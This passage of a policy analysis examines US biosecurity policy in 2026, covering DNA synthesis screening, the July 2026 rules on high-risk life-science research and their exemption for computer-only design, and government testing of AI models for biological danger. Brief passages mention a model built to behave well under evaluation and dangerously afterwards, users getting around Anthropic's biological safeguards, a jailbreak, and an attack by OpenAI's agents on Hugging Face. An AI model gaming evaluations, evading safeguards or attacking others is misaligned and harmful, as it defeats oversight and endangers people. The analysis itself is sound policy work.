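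But these defects do much more to explain why OSTP wanted a new policy than why it needed an extra 15 months. Trump's order allowed OSTP to revise the old framework, so it could have kept the framework running and added verification later. The new policy also leaves the hardest technical work unfinished, since NIST still has to set the standards and verify the screeners. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes NIST's benchmarks as maturing, so some of the delay may have gone into preparation. Even so, OSTP could have given NIST the same assignment in August 2025.

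The loss of staff better explains the delay. A policy involving Commerce, HHS, Agriculture, the FBI and every agency that funds life science needs somebody to circulate drafts and resolve objections, and former officials say the White House had lost most of the people who did this work. OSTP's policy on dangerous research, which came from the same executive order, was also about ten months late. A staff shortage would explain that delay too, but a technical problem with DNA screening would not. The former officials did not say that the cuts caused the delay in the screening policy, so the link is an inference from reported facts.

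ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues that biosecurity was a low priority for the administration after it dropped the old framework, and "largely fell off their radar" until a run of alarming AI incidents in 2026, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. This is an outside writer's judgement, and the article quotes no official in support.

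The order in which the policies appeared is some evidence that screening was a lower priority. OSTP finished the dangerous-research policy in July 2026, about four months before the screening policy, although the screening policy had the earlier deadline. Dangerous research was the main subject of the executive order and had been a political issue since Covid-19, so it isn't surprising that a small staff would start with it. The White House, however, says it had been working on policy for more than a year. Both could be true if officials cared about screening but always had something more urgent to do.

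The least supported explanation for the delay is a dispute over authority. Responsibilities did move between departments, and Ossoff's question about legal powers shows that OSTP's authority was under discussion in Congress. HHS and Commerce could also plausibly have delayed the policy by disagreeing over who would approve suppliers, but no official has publicly described such a disagreement, even anonymously. The final policy stayed within the same legal limits as the 2024 framework, since both work through federal funding, so OSTP did not need a new power to publish it.

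Staff shortages and low priority are therefore the most likely causes, and they are hard to separate. If the White House had considered DNA screening urgent, it could have hired people to write the policy. But whenever nobody there worked full time on biosecurity, no one was responsible for telling senior officials that the deadline had passed.

### Buyers and developers outside the rules

NSTM-6 applies through federal funding, so it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Officials are supposed to implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI finds no mechanism for doing so.

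A supplier that serves both universities and private firms might find it simpler to screen everyone than to run two systems, and Esvelt hopes that companies will do this. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost of screening. The policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with those that skip safeguards. Lone attackers, who worry biosecurity specialists most, are also unlikely to have a federal research grant, so the policy largely doesn't cover them.

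In an open letter to Congress published late on June 3, 2026, the signatories asked for a law that would make screening and record-keeping mandatory for every supplier of synthetic DNA and RNA and for makers of synthesis equipment. They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and the Nobel laureate David Baker, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Former White House officials also signed, as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reported. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter, stressed in its *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) that leaders of American DNA manufacturers had signed too.

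The letter called this "a rare moment of agreement across stakeholders that are often at odds." The agreement is real, but some of the parties give up little by agreeing. As ChinaTalk notes, the burden of screening falls mainly on DNA suppliers and hardly at all on AI developers, so an AI company that signs is asking for rules on another industry. The large DNA manufacturers already pay for screening and would gain from a law that made their competitors pay too. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the risks. None of this makes mandatory screening a bad idea, and suppliers that screen responsibly have a fair complaint about those that don't.

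The letter also shows that people can support screening while disagreeing about AI. An executive who thinks chatbots will soon help amateurs make pathogens can sign it alongside a biologist who thinks that is decades away, because mail-order DNA would be worth checking even without AI. Broad support for screening is therefore weak evidence of a consensus on how serious the AI threat is.

Bills in Congress would make screening compulsory, including one directing the Commerce Department to require it, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A law would also make the policy harder for the next president to undo. In July 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned OSTP that "policy whiplash between administrations" might discourage companies from investing in screening (ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis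 Screening Framework* (2025)). By then suppliers had prepared for one framework and seen a new president order its revision or replacement nine days after it took effect.

Developers of AI tools are also largely outside the policy. The Congressional Research Service points out that its duties fall on DNA suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on those who build biological design tools or the AI models behind them. NSTM-6 places no obligation on a company that releases a tool for designing new proteins. There is a good argument for this, since most designs are never synthesized and the supplier can check the few that are. But it relies heavily on screening software, which will have to improve as fast as the design tools.

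American rules have limited reach abroad, and ChinaTalk estimates that about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China. Hopkins thinks that access to the US market may persuade foreign suppliers to screen without a treaty. That incentive should work on companies that sell to American universities, but much less on companies that have never sold to them.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins raised another problem in the *Science* article that 王 summarises. The rules for benchtop machines apply to new equipment, but many laboratories already own older models. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but does not require them to.

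Even funders of DNA security work do not expect complete coverage soon. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a funder in the field. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. Meeting the first target could still leave almost a fifth of suppliers not screening fully. Sentinel Bio also wants public policies to leave attackers unsure which suppliers those are, which makes sense but will be difficult to combine with a public list of approved companies.

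Gronvall supports screening but regards it as one tool among many. She would put more money into vaccines, hospital readiness and other preparations for a pandemic, whether it came from nature or a laboratory.

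## The July 2026 rules on dangerous research and their exemption for computer-only work

DNA suppliers see a dangerous design only after someone has decided to build it. The government can intervene earlier when researchers apply for federal money, because they have to describe their plans. On July 28, 2026, the White House released rules for that stage, the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which OSTP had approved eight days earlier to carry out Executive Order 14292. The policy bars federal funding for the most dangerous laboratory work on pathogens. But researchers may still design new pathogens on a computer, as long as they don't plan to make them and no foreign "entity of concern" takes part.

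### Two restricted categories

The policy keeps the order's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research almost unchanged, including the seven outcomes and the condition that the work could seriously harm society (United States Government, 2026). A project counts if it aims to produce one of the outcomes or has a substantial risk of doing so. Agencies may not fund such work in any country. A footnote adds mirror organisms, microbes that scientists might one day build from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. In theory, they could threaten all life on Earth, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

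The other category, "international research of concern", depends mainly on who does the work and where. Agencies may not fund any life-science research in a country of concern, or research elsewhere abroad by a listed institution or person, even if the research is not dangerous. A study of wheat genetics in a listed country would be ineligible, for example. The Director of National Intelligence and the secretaries of State, Agriculture and HHS had 120 days to draw up the lists. Huxiu names China as one of the countries affected. In other countries, before funding work that could pose a threat, an agency must check that the local institution can oversee it properly.

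### Who reviews a proposal

The lead scientist has to state in writing whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function research or could turn into it. If it could, the scientist and a committee at her institution weigh the risks and benefits before applying. If an agency then considers funding the project, the scientist and committee write a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan has to change the experiment so that it cannot produce a prohibited result.

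The assessment and plan go to a single review body for the whole government, which should make a recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. The funding agency makes the final decision. The 2024 policy that these rules replaced called for department-level review of the riskier of two categories of research, so two departments could have reached different answers about similar experiments. A single body makes that less likely.

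The new body must include experts in medicine, public health, biodefence, law enforcement and national security. Intelligence and defence agencies can give it information. It could be one of the few places where health and security officials judge the same project together. The policy calls the body independent, although the funding agencies set it up. A bill that a Senate committee sent to the full Senate in September 2025 would instead create a Life Sciences Research Security Board by statute, so a later president could not abolish it without Congress (U.S. Senate, 2025).

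A scientist whose work unexpectedly looks like dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and tell her institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. The executive order's funding penalties can apply to her and her institution even if she did not recognise that an experiment had become dangerous. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project raises no concern.

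### From lists to consequences

Federal oversight used to depend heavily on which pathogen was being studied. In 2024, the Biden administration replaced a short list of pathogens with broad categories, as ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024) reported, and its rules would have sent more studies to special review. But they were narrower than an earlier proposal, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, overstates the change from 2024 by describing the new policy as replacing frameworks built around a limited list.

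The 2026 policy goes further and can cover work on any agent if the consequences could be bad enough. This suits AI-designed organisms well, because a reviewer can consider what a new virus might do even though it is on no list. But the policy is harder to apply than a list, which a biologist can check in a minute, because predicting an experiment's consequences takes judgement and two careful people may disagree.

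### One project, two proposals

Suppose a university team with an NIH grant wants to train a model that predicts how changes to a virus affect its properties, including how well it spreads. The team will use published data and check the predictions against other laboratories' existing results, so nobody will make or handle a virus. The policy does not prohibit this project. It also would not prohibit the team from using the model to design new viruses, because it expressly allows software that designs "novel forms of biological agents."

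The team still has some paperwork, because the policy counts bioinformatics as life-science research, and a university with federal life-science funding has to check all such research against the definitions. The definitions cover work "with a biological agent", meaning a microbe, a toxin or a harmful component of one, and a computer file does not easily fit. The lead scientist would probably state that the project raises no concern, and the government's review body would see it only if an agency objected or an auditor happened to pick it.

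Now the team adds a sentence to the proposal saying it will make the highest-ranked designs in the laboratory to test the model's predictions. The policy now applies, even though the model and the designs are the same. If the team is trying to make a virus that spreads better and could cause serious harm, no agency can fund the work. If better spread is only a possible side effect, the project goes to the review body, and the team has to redesign the experiment to rule out that effect.

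| Version of the project | Result under the policy |
|---|---|
| Train the model, or use it to design viruses that nobody plans to make | Not prohibited |
| Do the same computer work with a listed partner abroad | No federal funding |
| Make designs that might gain a dangerous property | Funding possible after outside review |
| Make designs in order to give a virus such a property, with a risk of serious harm | No federal funding |
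| Publish the designs, which a laboratory without federal money then makes | Outside the funding ban; the government encourages equivalent oversight |

The exemption depends on whether researchers plan to make something, which is easier to identify in a grant application than over the life of a project. A team might train a model first and decide two years later to build the designs. It would then have to tell the agency that its aims had changed, and the policy would apply from that point.

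Automated laboratories make it harder to separate computer-only work from laboratory work. The Congressional Research Service notes that some can run experiments with little or no human involvement. Design software could therefore send its designs directly to the machines that build them. A proposal to use such a system would presumably count as a plan to create the designed agent, but the policy doesn't address this case.

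### The case for leaving computer work alone

The policy gives no reason for the exemption. The best argument for it is that a design cannot infect anyone until somebody makes it, which also supports checking DNA orders. The government can therefore concentrate on the few designs that people try to build, using grant reviews and then DNA screening. This argument suits the agencies that control the physical steps, including NIST and HHS.

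Computational biology is also a large field, and very little of it is dangerous. If every team that modelled a virus had to wait 90 days for a review, vaccine research would slow down, as would other research in the field. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* emphasises that it is not meant to impede basic or applied research. NIH and the other research funders have the most to gain from the exemption, since they would otherwise have to process the extra reviews and explain the delays to their scientists.

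The administration also wants the United States to lead in AI and biotechnology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* discusses the exemption alongside the Genesis Mission. President Trump launched the mission in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research, and biotechnology is among its priorities. OSTP, the Commerce Department and the Energy Department's laboratories have an interest in keeping such work free of new restrictions.

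Some people who want strict limits on laboratory work seem comfortable with the exemption. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson praises the policy at length and does not object to the exemption. He writes weekly essays on risky virology for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against such research.

### The case against it

The argument from the physical step is weaker when the designer and the builder are different people. A federally funded team can publish a model that someone else, without federal money, uses to build a pathogen. Officials can order a laboratory to destroy a dangerous virus it has made, but once a university releases a dangerous model, people around the world may copy it before anyone notices the problem.

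The rule on foreign entities shows the weakness. An agency may not pay a laboratory in a listed country to help train the model, but that laboratory can download the finished model if the American team posts it online. A downloadable model has no barriers to access, and restricting access is difficult even when a company runs a model on its own servers. The Congressional Research Service describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic said users had got around its biological safeguards, including blocks on access from certain regions. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim they meant harm.

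The policy's definition of serious harm includes an "information hazard", and institutions with federal funding must avoid releasing information that compromises national security. An official could argue that this duty covers an unusually dangerous model. But the policy requires no outside review before release, so the institution would be judging its own work.

More than a year before the policy came out, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked Congress to extend oversight of dual-use research to computer-only work and the private sector. It wanted a narrow law focused on pathogens that could kill people on a global scale. Such a law would address the worry about research freedom well, because officials could leave most computational biology alone and examine only a few models before release.

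The new review body would need different expertise to do this. Its required fields include cybersecurity and ethics but not machine learning, although it can add fields. University committees must include at least five life-science experts but don't have to include anyone who builds AI models. CAISI, which tests AI models, would be better suited to the job.

Agencies that worry about deliberate misuse have reason to favor reviewing models before release. In 2024, Homeland Security wanted criteria for keeping some sensitive biological data out of public databases, and a dangerous model trained on such data raises a similar problem. The exemption also matters to intelligence agencies because they would have to track who was using a model after its release.

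These links between arguments and agencies are inferred from what the agencies do, and they can be wrong. For example, Jay Bhattacharya, who runs NIH, has promoted the policy in the Wall Street Journal and called it a "paradigm shift", though it restricts the scientists his agency funds. OSTP may have exempted computer-only work simply because the executive order was about research on physical agents, so the exemption doesn't prove that research agencies won an argument against security agencies.

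The exemption from the funding ban is easier to defend than the lack of any outside check before models are released. A ban on designing pathogens by computer would stop a lot of useful work, much of it on vaccines. A review of the few most capable models would be far less burdensome. Without one, the government relies on controls at later stages that do not bind privately funded builders.

### Too permissive or too restrictive

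ASPR says the policy replaces several subjective standards with a single, clear one. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls on risky pathogen research, disagrees. He told *Science* that the ways officials might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that he had given the 2024 policy an A minus and found it clearer than the older guidance.

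The text supports his complaint. It defines "significant negative societal consequences" as an event with a "substantially negative outcome", which is nearly circular, though it gives examples, such as a surge of patients that stops hospitals from functioning. The policy also bans dangerous gain-of-function research outright, but a footnote tells readers to weigh the possible medical benefits against the harm. A scientist could reasonably wonder whether a large enough benefit takes an experiment out of the banned category.

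Scientists had made the same complaint about the executive order in May 2025, according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, so OSTP had more than a year to answer it. Gronvall, who supports DNA screening, thinks the policy's purpose is to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. The ASM, a society of microbiologists, warns that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

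Supporters reply that no list could anticipate everything biologists might do. Wain-Hobson welcomes case-by-case review of the grey areas for that reason. Wain-Hobson's later essay, *Headwinds and harm*, challenged critics to name one drug, vaccine or test that came from dangerous gain-of-function work, as opposed to ordinary genetic research. The question is fair for the most extreme experiments, but it doesn't help a scientist who can't tell which of the two she is doing.

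The projects that NIH paused in 2025 suggest this is a real difficulty. Huxiu counts 40 paused projects, about half on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the others study antibodies and have no direct connection to a pathogen. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until the agency had its own guidance and the review body existed.

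The rules' vague wording may also push researchers toward computer work, which is exempt. A biologist who is unsure whether the rules cover an experiment risks her university's funding if she guesses wrong, but she can model the same virus on a computer without waiting for approval. Some of that shift would be good because it would reduce the risk of laboratory accidents, but it could also lead to more published designs that nobody has checked for danger.

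Guidance from the agencies could clear up much of this, but the policy sets two different deadlines for it. An early passage gives the agencies 180 days, until January 16, 2027, and a later one gives them 120 days, until November 17, 2026. Universities have to set up their committees within 180 days, so under the later deadline the guidance could arrive on the day the committees are due. CITI Program found that the policy is also inconsistent about whether every institution with federal life-science funding needs a committee or only those whose research might be dangerous. Universities and NIH's grant officers want these questions answered. Security officials have less reason to object to broad wording, because it lets them act on dangers that nobody foresaw.

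### OSTP's group on AI and biology

The policy's main provision for tracking computer-only work is one sentence, in which OSTP promises to convene an interagency group to "monitor advancements" where biology and AI overlap. The policy does not give the group power to review a project or delay the release of a model, although Nextgov called it an oversight body. It also does not specify the group's members, set a deadline, or require the group to report to anyone.

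It is not publicly known whether the group has met. The Congressional Research Service updated its brief on AI and biosecurity on November 16, nearly four months after OSTP approved the policy. The brief explains the computer-only exemption but does not mention the group. A November 17 summary by the law firm Jones Day (2026) mentions a separate working group on privately funded research but not this one. Officials often hold such meetings without announcing them, so these omissions are only weak evidence that OSTP has not convened the group.

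Former officials describe staff cuts, which are a reason to doubt that the AI group has done much. The policy also requires the White House to run a group that aligns the agencies' plans, and to approve every plan before it takes effect. The working group on private research needs staff too. The AI group's work is the easiest of these tasks to postpone because it has no deadline.

OSTP must review the whole policy at least every four years and take new technology into account. If the group is inactive and OSTP waits the full four years, the exemption for computer-only work could go without a formal review until 2030.

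## Testing AI models for biological danger: who does it and who sees the results

OSTP cannot monitor AI in biology unless someone tests the models. Most of that work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that examines AI systems before and after their release. CAISI cannot require companies to submit their models, so it relies on agreements with them. Outsiders know very little about what the tests have found on biology.

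### What a biological test measures

A capability test measures how much a model could help with dangerous biology if it had no safeguards. The simplest kind is an exam, such as the virology questions on which OpenAI's o3 beat most experts. A more realistic kind scores the plans people produce with the model's help. CSIS describes one that Anthropic ran on an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had set 80 per cent as the score at which a model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. One employee scored 91 per cent but the average was below 80, so an official who heard only one of those results would get the wrong impression.

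A safeguard test measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests and how easily a user can get around the refusals. A strong model with good safeguards may be safer to release than a weaker model with none, so an agency needs results from both capability and safeguard tests. For capability tests, companies often give CAISI versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Otherwise, a low score might only mean that the model refused to answer.

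Hopkins warns in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* that a hostile state could also fool tests by building a model that behaves well during an evaluation but does something dangerous once scientists are using it.

No single department can do all of this testing. Commerce has access to the models through its agreements with the companies. HHS employs people who can judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is correct. The Pentagon and the Energy Department's laboratories have classified knowledge of weapons, and the intelligence agencies know the most about who might want them.

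If a model explains a difficult laboratory step well, a virologist can confirm the explanation is right but may not know whether that step ever delayed a real weapons programme. A weapons specialist might know that, and an intelligence analyst might know whether anyone is struggling with the step today. If Commerce graded the test on its own, it would learn only that the model had answered a hard question correctly.

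### CAISI and the TRAINS taskforce

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It made its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024, and announced them in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and gave it its present purpose, and complained of regulation "used under the guise of national security." Its core work stayed largely the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In autumn 2026 it was given another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses the president's preferred term for AI, "Super Intelligence."

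On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its two older agreements. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Tom's Hardware describes the five companies with agreements as all of the major American developers, but that leaves out Meta.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, can tell a company that a model is dangerous but has no power to stop its release. CAISI describes its job as making voluntary agreements and leading unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." No statute guarantees its existence, and by May 2026 Congress had passed none of the bills drafted to change that.

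The other agencies take part through a taskforce called TRAINS, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. NIST announced it on November 20, 2024, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, with the institute as chair. The founding members were the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, including PNNL (PNNL, 2024); Homeland Security; and NIH. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

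TRAINS brings together nearly every kind of expertise that a biological test needs. Its members are supposed to develop tests, try to break models and carry out joint assessments of national security risks. A joint assessment of AI and biology would be close to the shared view that the departments lack, but TRAINS does not appear to have published one.

The health agencies have a smaller role than the subject seems to call for. NIH was the only HHS agency among the founding members of TRAINS, so CDC and the preparedness office, ASPR, were not included. HHS is also missing from the partner agencies named in CAISI's mandate, although biosecurity is one of the three risks in that mandate. The omission dates back to June 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce created CAISI with the same list of partners. But the list only gives examples, and HHS is not entirely excluded from the work, since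 NIH has a seat on TRAINS.

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns lost the job in April after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun asking why in August. It also put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. NIST lists newer guidance on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing, so "stopped publishing" is a little too strong. The material outsiders lack is mainly the test results.

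There is a reasonable case for keeping some biological test results secret, since an attacker could learn from a detailed report which model to use and what to ask it. That doesn't justify withholding everything, because CAISI could publish whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold without describing the questions. Even that would let Congress and the health agencies see whether the danger was growing.

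DualChem, the first benchmark from CAISI's partnership with the company Scale AI, helps agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Its release shows that some publication on sensitive subjects is possible, though it does not fill the gap in biology.

Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees might alter or soften findings, including those on biological weapons, to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and attention. Both could happen, and a more influential CAISI would help the health and security agencies only if they still saw the original results.

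### What the AI Action Plan assigned

The AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, gave CAISI its leading role in testing. It assigned biosecurity work to several agencies, and Hopkins sets out what each was assigned.

| Assignment | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require federally funded institutions to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders, with enforcement | White House policy issued in November 2026, due to take full effect in October 2027 |
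| Have OSTP bring suppliers and officials together to create a way of sharing data on suspicious customers | Unclear |
| Have CAISI test leading models with agencies that know biology | Under way, with little public information on biological results |
| Have CAISI assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries | Under way; NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model |
| Recruit leading AI researchers to CAISI, NIST, Energy, Defense and the intelligence agencies | Set back at CAISI, which lost two directors within months |
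| Explore a programme to sequence the genomes of life on federal land, partly to train biological models | Unclear |

Sharing customer data addresses a weakness in DNA screening. An attacker could split a dangerous sequence into harmless-looking pieces, order each from a different supplier and join them later. Hopkins suggests that an independent body could collect reports from all the suppliers and look for pieces that fit together, without letting competitors read one another's orders. She thinks Congress would probably have to pay for it.

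By contrast, the genome programme would give researchers more data, which would help them build better biological models, as the National Academies wanted. Hopkins asks for exceptions or controlled access for data on possible pandemic pathogens, which is closer to Homeland Security's position in 2024. The plan therefore contains both sides of the old dispute over data, which OSTP and the science agencies will have to settle when they decide what to sequence and who may download it.

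Hopkins also suggests that CAISI spend its small budget by starting with the worst outcome, a pandemic, working out which AI capabilities could contribute to one, and testing for those. Companies already run dozens of expensive biological tests, and copying them all would use up CAISI's money on lesser dangers. Her approach would suit both health and security officials, since both have reason to put pandemics near the top of their concerns.

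### How hacking brought back government review

In 2025 the president's team wanted to remove barriers to AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that after the alarm over hacking in spring 2026, officials came to support the kind of government oversight of unreleased models that they had once rejected.

Anthropic's Mythos model caused the most alarm. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes how Anthropic thought the model's hacking ability too dangerous for an immediate general release and gave access to selected cyber defenders first. By early May, the White House was considering an order requiring developers to submit models for review before release.

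The dispute over the AI executive order was one of the few open signs of conflict inside the government over AI testing. The president backed away from signing the order in May over concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports weeks of conflict within the White House and says the earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR Group, describes a limit of up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. The dispute was about how hard to press AI companies. There is no sign that the two sides were divided over biology or corresponded to particular departments.

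Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which the president signed on June 2, lets developers choose to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House had denied on social media that it was overseeing AI models, calling that degree of intervention "government overreach."

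The order's text is the best evidence that hacking drove the change. A model counts as a "covered frontier model" if it passes a threshold for "advanced cyber capabilities," which the director of the NSA sets using a classified test. The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of Homeland Security's cyber agency. The Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments design the review process. The order does not mention biology or name HHS or the Energy Department.

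General-purpose models that are very good at biology will often be good at hacking too, so the review may catch many of them. It would probably miss specialist biological design tools. Hopkins points out that these tools are smaller than the leading chatbots but may have more worrying biological abilities because of their training data.

Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that assessments under the order may also build on CAISI's existing evaluations, which do cover biology. In the final order, the White House added the Commerce Secretary to the chain of consultation, which in the May draft went directly to the director of NIST. Commerce may have wanted more control over its own testers, but the change could equally be ordinary drafting, since orders usually assign work to a department's head.

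The finished framework is secret, so it is hard to tell whether officials used any of these openings for biology. A White House official told Axios that it was complete by the deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune on August 4 that the White House had no plans to publish it and would show it only to selected companies. It was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). AI companies involved in the process may therefore know more about federal testing policy than health officials who are not.

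Biology gained attention later, which ChinaTalk attributes to the temporary ban on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and to the Hugging Face attack. The August initiative with a senior HHS official fits that order of events.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 12, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an order that said it did not make approval of models mandatory. The directive to Anthropic barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models inside or outside the United States. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic said it had to switch off the models for all customers to comply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic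 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the government's use of export controls. Anthropic restored access on June 30, after reaching an agreement with the government.

The government was involved in the suspension, but nothing known about it points to biology as the reason. Anthropic said that the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern." Hersman writes that the company disputed the decision and described the trigger as a jailbreak that worked only in limited circumstances. She discusses the suspension as part of the alarm over hacking. The government did not give its reasons publicly, so a biological concern remains possible.

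The suspension still matters for biological testing, because testing depends on trust. The published accounts refer only to "the government", but Commerce normally handles export controls on commercial technology. If it handled this one, the department that asks companies to share their models voluntarily also took one off the market, and a company might reasonably hesitate to tell it about a biological weakness in a model.

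In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, Tom's Hardware reports. Two months later CAISI announced that Anthropic had renegotiated its testing agreement. Defense and Commerce were publicly treating the company very differently, although both belong to the taskforce that helps test its models. The dispute with the Pentagon could affect whether Anthropic wants Pentagon scientists to examine its systems, even though it wasn't about biology.

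### What companies tell the government

AI developers and outside testers were telling officials about biological risk well before the alarm over hacking. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, brought a sealed container to a White House office building. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly, and he told officials that a chatbot had given him the recipe. RAND describes the briefing as a powerful message to security officials, but it was a poor measure of the risk because a trained scientist had gathered the materials and nobody had shown that a beginner could assemble them.

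OpenAI briefed the administration in summer 2025 as its models approached the company's "high" rating in biology, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In July, the newspaper reported, the company invited more than 50 government experts to its San Francisco headquarters to discuss how its systems could help with biological defence. OpenAI has since worked with the administration to give officials access to Rosalind, a special version of GPT for biological defence.

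The account of OpenAI's 2026 briefings on biological risk comes from one unnamed person, who did not identify the half-dozen agencies involved. If these included both health and security agencies, officials from both heard the same evidence. Unlike a joint assessment, however, briefings let each agency interpret the evidence in its own way. The company also chooses what evidence to present. OpenAI was warning officials about a danger while offering them a product to defend against it, which is a reason to have someone else check the warning.

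### What each side cannot see

AI companies can see what users ask their models, but they lack the classified intelligence they would need to judge which questions matter. Hersman, who once ran the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argues that companies need this intelligence to design useful safeguards, and that the government needs companies to report suspicious behaviour promptly.

Suppose intelligence analysts know that a foreign weapons programme is struggling with one stage of production. An AI company notices an account asking many questions about that stage, but does nothing because thousands of legitimate scientists ask similar questions. Together, the two pieces of information would be a useful warning, but the company doesn't know about the programme's difficulty and the analysts never learn about the account.

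Some of the obstacles to sharing information are legal. Export control and nonproliferation laws restrict sharing information that could help someone build a weapon. A company that passes on a dangerous finding in the wrong way could face civil penalties or criminal charges, so Hersman thinks keeping quiet is often safer. Companies that pool information with one another may also violate competition law. And many employees of AI companies are foreign citizens or have no security clearance, so officials cannot freely share intelligence with them.

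Computer security has fewer of these problems. Cyberattacks are common, and companies and officials have organisations for exchanging at least unclassified warnings about them. Biological attacks are rare, the relevant intelligence is more sensitive, and Hersman finds no similar established channel. She may understate what exists, since CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments, but such testing doesn't tell developers whom to watch for after they release a model.

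A presidential memorandum of June 5 gave agencies 120 days to partner with companies to share threat intelligence and jointly test models. Hersman calls the White House's guidance "cyber-focused" and wants a permanent federal centre for AI risk information that would start with biology.

### Whether officials depend too much on the companies

Relying on companies for testing arguably distorts the government's priorities. Developers mostly test the chatbots they sell, and some of their best-known thresholds concern help for novices. Officials who rely on these tests will learn much more about the risk from amateurs than about the design tools that could help skilled teams. CSIS wants CAISI to test the leading design tools, including noncommercial ones. Evo 2, for example, came from a nonprofit institute, Stanford University and the chip designer Nvidia, none of which is among the five companies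 with announced CAISI agreements.

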